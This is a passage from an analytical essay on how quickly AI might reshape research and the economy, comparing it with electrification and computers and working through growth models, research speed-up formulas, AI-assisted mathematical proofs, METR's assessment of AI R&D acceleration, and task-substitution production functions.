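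| Factories | 1883, first motor drive | 1929, motors supply 78% of power | 46 | Main cause, with dearer labour |
| Industrial research | 1900, General Electric's laboratory | about 1940 | 40 | One cause among several |
| Utility regulation | 1907, first strong state commissions | 1935, federal law | 28 | Direct cause |
| High schools | 1910 | 1940, half of 18-year-olds graduate | 30 | Mostly coincidence |

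The four systems began to change over a span of 27 years but finished within 11 years of one another, whereas in Britain the completions were 56 years apart. If the whole period from 1883 to 1940 had taken a decade, all four would have finished within two years of one another. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, though, because the high schools would probably have grown anyway. The table also omits agriculture, which would have finished a good deal later, since only about one American farm in ten had mains power in the mid-1930s.

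### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By Paul David's figures, American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David replied that people in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about dynamos.

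His case rested partly on timing. Computers supplied 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, so when economists began to worry, the economy was about as computerised as factories had been electrified at the start of the twentieth century. His case also rested on how offices used the machines. Many firms ran their new personal computers as terminals for the old mainframe, or used them to produce more reports, without rethinking who did what. Taftville's owners had done much the same when they belted a motor to the old shafts.

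The parallel is weaker on speed. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, and computers made the same climb in 18. David objected that computers are more fairly compared with the small motors that drove individual machines and hoists, whose share grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, against 26.4% for computers between 1979 and 1997. But he extrapolated the 1997 figure from 1990–92, which makes the close match less convincing. He also warned that the history of the dynamo cannot predict the path of the computer.

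Productivity growth eventually picked up. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade, and then growth slowed again. Some of the faster growth came from companies that made computers and chips, and some from retailers and wholesalers that had reorganised their supply chains around computers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain the pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also invests in new routines, training and software. National accounts miss most of this investment because nobody sells it. For example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. One year, ten of them spend their time redesigning the firm's work, so recorded output falls from $10 million to $9 million, although the redesign is worth perhaps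 $1 million. The next year all 100 return to production and use the better routines to make $10.5 million of goods. Official productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 17%. If the redesign is counted, output was flat and then rose by about 5%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

The three economists estimated the hidden investment from the value that stock markets place on firms' computer capital. After they adjusted for the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. This correction is large, but it only changes how productivity is measured. Statistics may therefore show an AI transformation late, and the reorganisation would still take just as long.

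### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, apply this history to AI. They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and finally reorganise their work, rules and habits around them. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives a large language model as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product.

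Each stage has its own speed limit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but questioning analysis, sets them out:

- Invention is quick where a system can practise cheaply. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes injure people, and took some two decades.
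- A product must be reliable as well as capable. A tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.
- Much of what a firm knows about its own work exists only in its employees' heads, so neither a model nor a new manager can simply read it.
- Reorganisation takes agreement, and in medicine or economic policy it also takes trials on people, which societies are right to ration.

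Slow adoption also slows invention if engineers can improve a system only by watching it in use.

In the latest statement of the view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce a non-profit research group that will study such bottlenecks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than capabilities do. They now put more emphasis on easing the bottlenecks. For example, they want to know how to test drugs faster if clinical trials would hold up drugs designed by AI. Bottlenecks that people can ease are less certain to keep the transformation slow.

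In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement intervenes. An intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so the framework can't be used to rule one out. People still dispute whether products, adoption and reorganisation would keep their speed limits if invention no longer had one. Narayanan thinks they largely would, since he sees no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everybody out of work.

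A critical essay, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but objects that it may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. This objection is about the eventual size of the change, so one can accept it and still expect the change to take decades.

Expert forecasts support a long delay less than they seem to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper interprets the later date as including time for deployment. However, Katja Grace and the other researchers who ran the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both dates. The 69-year gap probably owes more to the wording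 of the questions than to any view about how fast technology spreads.

### Could AI install itself?

AI might be able to redesign the workplaces that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. According to Second Thoughts, people who expect rapid change are likely to reply that earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs, whereas AI may adapt itself to the job. An AI agent can read a firm's old software, write the code that connects to it, draft the training manual and propose a new way of working.

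Several of the delays that slowed electricity would be shorter or absent with AI. Firms can reach AI over the existing internet, so they don't have to wait for power stations as factories did. They also don't have to replace their equipment the way factories rebuilt machine tools, because an AI agent can use screens and documents made for people. Firms that keep their old systems running also have less to write off.

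Electrification had its own version of self-installation. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. Utilities used services like this to win over many small firms and builders of new factories. They had much less success with firms that already owned a power plant, for which the price of installation was not the main obstacle.

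A technology that is easy to install can also preserve the old way of working. The quickest way to electrify a factory was to belt a motor to its existing shafts, and this brought the smallest gain. Similarly, an AI that fits into an existing job lets a firm keep the same jobs, departments and approval procedures.

Even if AI did all the technical work superbly, it would speed up change in some systems more than in others. Suppose a retailer and a court would each need ten years to reorganise without AI. The retailer would spend eight of those years on software and the redesign of work, and two on agreement and trials. The court would spend two on the technical work and eight on consultation, new rules and appeals. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the retailer finishes in 2.8 years and the court in 8.2, more than five years later.

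The argument that AI could install itself is strongest where newcomers can enter freely. A company designed around AI has no equivalent of the old factory shafts to replace, and if it is much cheaper than its rivals, they must copy it or close. A start-up could offer AI tutoring within a week, but no start-up can open a rival court. Self-installing AI is therefore a good reason to expect shorter delays than electricity's, but it gives little reason to expect the same delay in every social system.

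### How fast are firms adopting AI?

Surveys show that firms' use of AI is growing rapidly from a low base. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 8% of EU firms with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In the United States, where the Census Bureau also counts the smallest firms, 3.7% used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, 5.4% in February 2024 and close to 10% by the autumn of 2025. The share then rose to about 17%, but much of that rise came from a change in the survey question, which began to cover AI use in any business function.

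Industries differ far more than the averages suggest.

| Survey | All firms | Highest industry | Lowest industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 2024 | 5.4% | Information, 18.1% | Construction and agriculture, 1.4% |
| European Union, 2024 | 13.5% | Information and communication, 48.7% | Construction, 6.1% |

These figures count a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one employee who uses it to summarise emails. Depth of use is harder to measure. In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but only about one worker in nine used it every working day. They estimated, according to Second Thoughts, that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. That was before AI agents could carry out long tasks alone,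 so AI's share of work has probably risen a great deal since.

| Technology | Years since launch | Reach in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Factory electricity | 6 (1889) | under 0.5% of mechanical power |
| Factory electricity | 16 (1899) | just under 5% of mechanical power |
| Personal computer | 3 (1984) | 20% of adults |
| Internet | 2 (1997) | 20% of adults |
| Generative AI | 2 (2024) | 40% of adults; 0.5–3.5% of working hours |

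Generative AI has gained users about twice as fast as the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive and its owner used it for hours, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. After allowing for these differences, they think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. Bick, Blandin and Deming's results partly support them, since AI adoption at work was only about as fast as the PC's.

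AI looks to be spreading faster than electricity did, even when measured by depth of use. Within two years, AI reached a share of working hours that falls in a range electricity took roughly six to sixteen years to cross as a share of factory power. The measures aren't equivalent, because a motor that supplies 3% of a factory's power does all of that work, whereas a chatbot used for 3% of working hours may save only a few minutes in each hour. Still, the comparison suggests that AI's early spread is several times faster than electricity's, and the industry figures show that it is no more even. In 2024, European firms in information and communication were eight times as likely to use AI as those in construction.

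## Research: how AI could speed up discovery, and where it cannot

The delays that slowed electricity came after the invention, as factories waited for power stations, machine tools and new buildings. Unlike electric motors, AI already does part of the work of improving its own technology, so the pace of invention might one day stop depending on how fast people think. That would help some sciences more than others, depending on how much of their work is thinking and how much is waiting for something to grow, react or heal.

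### The idea equation

Growth economists describe research with an equation for the production of ideas:

dQ/dt = q · R^λ · Q^φ

Q is the level a technology has reached, for example how much useful work an AI system does with a fixed amount of computing, and dQ/dt is how fast that level rises. R is research effort, counted in full-time researchers or their equivalent, and q is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make a hundred times as much progress. If it is 0.75, they make only about 32 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries provide tools for later ones, and negative if the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

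While people do the research, R grows slowly. Suppose instead that AI does it, and that an AI twice as good supplies twice as much effort, so that R = cQ for some constant c. The equation becomes

dQ/dt = a · Q^(λ+φ), where a = q · c^λ

Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate, a · Q^(λ+φ−1). If λ+φ equals one, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If λ+φ is less than one, the rate falls as Q rises. If λ+φ is more than one, every improvement raises the rate, so growth is faster than exponential.

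In the last case the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Write ε for λ+φ−1, and Q₀ for the level at the start. Separating the variables and integrating from time zero gives

Q₀^(−ε) − Q^(−ε) = ε · a · t

As Q grows without limit, Q^(−ε) shrinks to zero, which happens when t reaches

T = Q₀^(−ε) / (ε · a) = 1 / (ε · g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. For example, if Q is growing at 50% a year (compounded continuously) and ε is 0.5, T is four years. The first doubling takes 14 months, the second 10 and the third 7. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. If ε is 0.1, T is twenty years. If ε is zero or negative, the date never comes.

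Nobody knows whether λ+φ exceeds one for AI. When effort grows steadily, each doubling of R eventually brings λ/(1−φ) doublings of Q, so the condition is met if twice the research makes AI software more than twice as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cite estimates from several kinds of software that it generally does, and put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at roughly even. Otherwise, they write, progress would speed up briefly and then slow, with the first AI researchers building successors that perform twice as well, those successors managing a factor of 1.5, and so on.

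Even if the condition holds, something would stop the curve before T. In the four-year example, the ninth doubling would have to take less than four weeks. If every doubling requires a month-long training run, growth settles at that point into one doubling a month, which is extremely fast but ordinary exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape. Digital researchers who think at superhuman speed would still have to wait for ever larger experiments and for factories to make better chips. A self-improving system also needs a quick, reliable measure of whether it has improved, and nobody has one for general intelligence beyond the human level. The ceiling could still be high. By one rough measure from MacAskill and Moorhouse, language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain has used by adulthood.

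### A century of progress in a decade

For technology as a whole, the growth implied by the equation looks much less explosive. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ as 0.75 and use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to a φ of −1.4, so λ+φ is −0.65. With these figures, once technology has doubled, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep it improving at the same percentage rate. Their case for a very fast decade therefore requires AI to supply research effort much faster than ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't require a singularity in the mathematical sense.

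The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affected total research effort while AI did little of the research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, the total grows nearly as fast as AI's contribution.

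On their figures, fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about a 620-fold increase in the number of researchers. Currently, 4% more researchers a year gives 1.25% more productivity a year. To sustain ten times that pace, the number of researchers would have to grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over ten years. With λ at 0.75, making progress ten times faster from the start would also require an immediate 21.5-fold increase. In their conservative scenario, with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs, AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade.

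| Assumption | Growth in research effort over ten years | Progress, in years at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 1.5-fold | 10 |
| Needed for a century | about 620-fold | 100 |
| Conservative AI scenario | 10 million-fold | more than 300 |
| Same effort, logarithmic returns | 10 million-fold | about 70 |

The last row comes from a less favourable model that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, AI researchers do the easily divided work first, and each further tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear". But progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average speed-up is about sevenfold, which gives about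 seventy years of progress in the decade rather than a hundred, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

So the conclusion depends on how much extra thinking helps at scales nobody has seen. Bloom's data cover a period in which effective research effort rose about 20-fold, and the argument extrapolates from that to a ten-million-fold increase. The error could go either way. Large research efforts may look wasteful partly because the most able people become researchers first and later recruits are weaker. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number grows, so λ for AI could be closer to one.

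The premise that AI will match human researchers rests on the trend in AI's abilities. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They estimated that if this continued, AI could within three to six years automate many tasks that take an expert up to a month. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly at the skills AI research needs, and that their progress was becoming harder to measure. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even the hard tests consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback. Working researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

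The remaining objection is that research needs equipment and experiments as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress. Whether it makes sense to average fields with weak links between them is a question for the economy as a whole. But their answer implies that scientific fields need not all advance at once, because it allows for a century's worth of progress with none in medicine.

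### Fields that think and fields that wait

A formula from computer engineering, usually called Amdahl's law, shows how uneven the gains could be. If a share p of a project's time goes on work that AI makes k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

| Project | Share AI speeds up | k = 10 | k = 100 | k unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
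| Mostly thinking, such as pure mathematics | 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| Half thinking, half experiment | 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Drug programme | 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

The shares are illustrative. If k were unlimited, ten years would produce 200 years' worth of projects in the first field and less than 17 years' worth in the last. The drug programme gets most of its benefit early. Making AI think ten times faster cuts its duration by 36%, and all later improvements in AI combined could cut at most another 4 percentage points.

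Real drug programmes may be slower still. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the American trade body BIO found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval: 2.3 years in phase I, 3.6 in phase II, 3.3 in phase III and 1.3 with the regulator. Discovery and animal tests typically take about five years before that. If AI cut those five years to an afternoon, the whole programme would run about 1.5 times as fast.

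Some of the waiting is biological. The standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats takes two years, because that's most of a rat's life. International guidelines call for at least twelve months of data on how a drug keeps in storage. But much of the ten years goes on recruiting patients, raising money between phases and waiting for decisions, all of which people can shorten. BioNTech and Pfizer gave volunteers the first doses of their Covid vaccine in April 2020 and had British authorisation by early December. They overlapped the phases and recruited tens of thousands of volunteers, and enough of them caught Covid to show quickly whether the vaccine worked. Even then, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the American regulator's advisory meeting came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency must give fifteen days' public notice.

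The formula also counts only how long a project takes, and AI might raise the share of projects that succeed. BIO found that 7.9% of drugs entering phase I eventually reached patients. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with 52% in BIO's figures. About 40% passed phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, compared with 29% in BIO's figures. The phase II sample was tiny, so that difference may be due to chance. If both rates held up and drugs passed the later stages at the usual rate, about 18% of drugs entering phase I would reach patients, more than twice the share BIO found, though each would take just as long to develop.

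Structural biology has a similar gap. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, work that would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. It mostly gives the final shape, and biologists still use experiments to see how a protein binds to other molecules, which drug designers often need to know.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's best reply to the formula is that p can rise. If thinking were abundant, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing one good experiment, and simulations could replace other experiments. If an AI halved the waiting in the drug programme from 60% of the original time to 30%, the maximum speedup would double from 1.67 times to 3.33 times, but medicine would still be far behind mathematics.

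### Mathematics in late 2026

The formula predicts the largest gains in mathematics, where AI has also made its most impressive discoveries. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the number of primes below any given size stays very close to a standard estimate, and many mathematicians considered this the most important open problem in their field. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem, and that Claude came up with a decisive idea near the end.

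The proof is a library of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified it within a day. They confirmed that Lean's standard library states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools compared the theorem the code proves with the standard statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

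No one can yet read the proof as an argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that when Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In October, experts had managed to make sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

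People also caught up quickly with an AI-generated result about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing depends. The schoolbook method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and decades of work brought it to about 2.371 by 2024. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable over the complex numbers, and on 24 November it released another showing that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists several mathematicians who had already re-proved the October bound or extended it to other number systems. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote an explanation with an explicit algorithm, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*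 (2026), before the end of October.

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, the lowest value it could have, since any method must produce all n² entries of the answer. The proof won't make computers faster, because it concerns how the amount of work grows for enormous grids, not how much is needed at the sizes programmers use. Mathematics can therefore advance a great deal without changing the industries that use it.

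### AI research on AI

The feedback loop depends on a different field, AI development, which is mostly done on computers but requires a great many experiments. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic wrote in an early November 2026 filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. The company meets the threshold when its models improve at twice their best sustained pace from before AI helped much, and AI's own work is a plausible reason for the speedup.

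The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scores of public models alone would also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Including those scores gives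 an estimated speed-up of about 1.9 times.

Doubling the pace took far more than twice the research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If each initially contributes half the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software requires both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the output. Ideas also get harder to find once the easy ones have been used, so she estimates the required speed-up in research work at roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

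The speed-up formula can reproduce these numbers for autumn 2026. If 56% of the work runs ten times faster, the whole runs twice as fast. Even unlimited thinking would make the whole only 2.25 times faster, because experiments would take up nearly all the remaining time. Cotra's model has no such ceiling, so another tenfold increase in labour would make software progress about three times faster again.

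Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each step of the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Better AI has supplied much more research labour than he expected. That labour has raised total research effort without causing a shortage of computing for experiments. This is evidence against the view of economists who expected an immediate bottleneck, though he thinks one could still arise later. The extra effort has also improved AI slightly more than he expected. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely but "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

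Checking results is also much slower in AI research than in mathematics. Lean can quickly check whether a step in a proof is valid, but a promising result from a new training method may come from luck or a badly chosen comparison, and researchers need more experiments to find out. Claude's help with the Riemann hypothesis is therefore only weak evidence that AI could invent better training methods by itself.

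### Problems, proofs and credit

When proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians have to decide which are worth having. AI systems already produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, far more than specialists can read. A famous conjecture is an obvious target for a company because everyone understands that it was hard. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies use such milestones as publicity. It adds that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that a proof nobody understands doesn't advance understanding in the same way.

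Proof checking has changed the most. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a partly computer-based proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct, and Hales and his colleagues didn't finish a formal proof until 2014. The equivalent process for the Riemann hypothesis took a day. Formal checking matters even more for AI than it did for Hales, because mistakes now come in large numbers. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalised, after someone found a sign error.

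The Association for Human Mathematics also asserted, on the day of the announcement, that no mathematician could be fully certain the Riemann proof was correct. The checks mostly resolve that doubt, but they don't address the association's other complaint, that no person understands the proof or can take responsibility for it. The volunteers who certified the proof congratulated Alpöge alone, while Alpöge says that he and Claude found it. Most scientific journals refuse to list an AI as an author because an author must answer for the work, but that rule is awkward to apply when the human author can't follow the work.

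Mathematicians can use the program Lean to check a formal proof, but peer reviewers in other fields have no equivalent. To check the result in a chemistry paper, another laboratory has to repeat the experiment. If AI writes ten times as many papers and laboratories can repeat no more experiments than before, the delay will shift from writing papers to checking their results.

Doctoral training will be slow to adapt. Students usually learn on problems that a supervisor thinks are new but manageable, and AI is likely to solve those problems first. Even at the seven-month doubling time that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, the length of tasks AI can complete would double more than eight times during a five-year doctorate that starts in 2026, and no department can plan a course for that. Some of the work will probably move towards explanation, as Shpilka's paper suggests.

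Much of this happened earlier in industrial laboratories. By the 1920s, company chemists worked in salaried teams on problems their managers chose, signed their patents over to the firm and published only what it allowed. People objected to corporate control of science then too. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and a research director at General Electric would have recognised that reason. But other chemists could understand what General Electric's chemists discovered, whereas people may not be able to understand what an AI discovers.

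A technology that does research on itself has only partial precedents. Toolmakers have long used machine tools to cut the parts for better machine tools, and for decades engineers have used computers to design computer chips. General Electric's laboratory improved the light bulb, and better bulbs let its chemists work later into the evening. In all three cases people did the inventing, and each new generation of equipment gave them a one-time increase in productivity.

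## Production: whether fast progress in some tasks lifts the whole economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat scientific progress as an average, so a lot of progress in mathematics can make up for very little in medicine. Economic output doesn't average this way, because unlimited software can't make up for a missing electrician. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which ones to invert.

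American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the car engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will change it, but he expects weak links to delay the large gains. Economists also call this idea the O-ring theory, after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however good the other parts were.

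### How one scarce task limits the whole

Economists usually write the idea down as a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = ( Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^ρ )^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people and machines perform, αᵢ is a weight for how much that task matters, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is above one, doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and the scarce tasks limit output.

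For example, if an economy has two equally important halves and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B), where A and B are the amounts the two halves produce. If both are 1, output is 1. If A rises to 10 and B stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. If A rises to 100, output is 1.98, whereas the plain average of A and B is 50.5. Output stays below 2 however large A becomes.

### When part of the work becomes free

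The same function gives the most that AI could add by doing some tasks without limit while the workers and machines on all other tasks stay where they are. Let F be the amount of the tasks AI does and R the amount of the others, with weights a and b:

Y^ρ = a · F^ρ + b · R^ρ

In competitive markets, each group's share of total costs equals its share of this sum. So if AI's tasks made up a share s of costs beforehand,

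b · R^ρ = (1 − s) · Y^ρ

As F grows without limit, F^ρ shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. The new output Y′ therefore satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s) · Y^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ, which is σ/(σ−1), gives

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by 0.98⁻¹, or about 1.02. If σ is 0.8, it would multiply output by 0.98⁻⁴, or about 1.08. For tasks that make up half of all costs, the factor would be 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8.

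In practice, the programmers would look for other work. If every task uses the same kind of inputs and the freed inputs move without loss, the remaining tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as much labour and equipment as before. This multiplies the gain by the same factor, so the exponent becomes 1/(σ−1).

| Share of costs that AI makes free | σ | Output if other inputs stay fixed | Output if freed inputs move |
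|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.03 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 16 | 32 |

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, highlights one of the essay's estimates. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19%, the figure in the table for a σ of 0.2 and fixed inputs. If displaced workers such as accountants and lawyers all found equally productive work elsewhere, GDP would more than double. Neither extreme is realistic, because an accountant would need years of training to rewire a house, but few accountants would stay idle for life. The gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise towards the higher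 one over a working generation.

Nobody has measured σ for AI. Most studies estimate how easily capital replaces labour, and they find values between about 0.3 and 0.7. The σ between tasks should be lower still, because those estimates also include firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines. Past evidence therefore makes values near 0.8 look unlikely, along with the sixteenfold gain that depends on them.

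### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this function to work out what automation has contributed to American growth. In their model, either a worker or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm that switches as soon as the costs are equal gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Suppose a warehouse replaces a packer with a machine when each costs $20 an hour. If the machine's cost then falls by 3.6% a year relative to the packer's, after twenty years it does the work for less than half of what a packer would cost.

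Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when machines took over which tasks. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks (100 for car-making) and estimated how much of each task machines did in successive decades. For private business as a whole, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

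The next steps use official statistics. Labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, and in the model this adds the automation rate divided by (1 − σ) to that growth. With an automation rate of 1.7% a year and σ at 0.3, the addition is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the total growth. All other sources of growth in labour's productivity, including people getting better at their tasks, therefore contributed at most −0.1% a year combined. TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2% a year. Capital received about 35% of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers.

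Jones and Tonetti then suppose that firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that hardly any income went to capital, and further improvements would have made almost no difference. At least 87% of the growth in private-business TFP since 1950 would not have happened.

This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the concentration of workers explains only 1.2 of the 2.3 points. That leaves 1.1 points, close to the whole growth of TFP, for workers' own improvement and other sources. The machines' lead over workers also drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in their results.

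### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research itself. They use the same idea equation as the growth economists in the previous section. They run the model once with machines improving at their historical pace across all business, and once with every machine improving as fast as those in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers.

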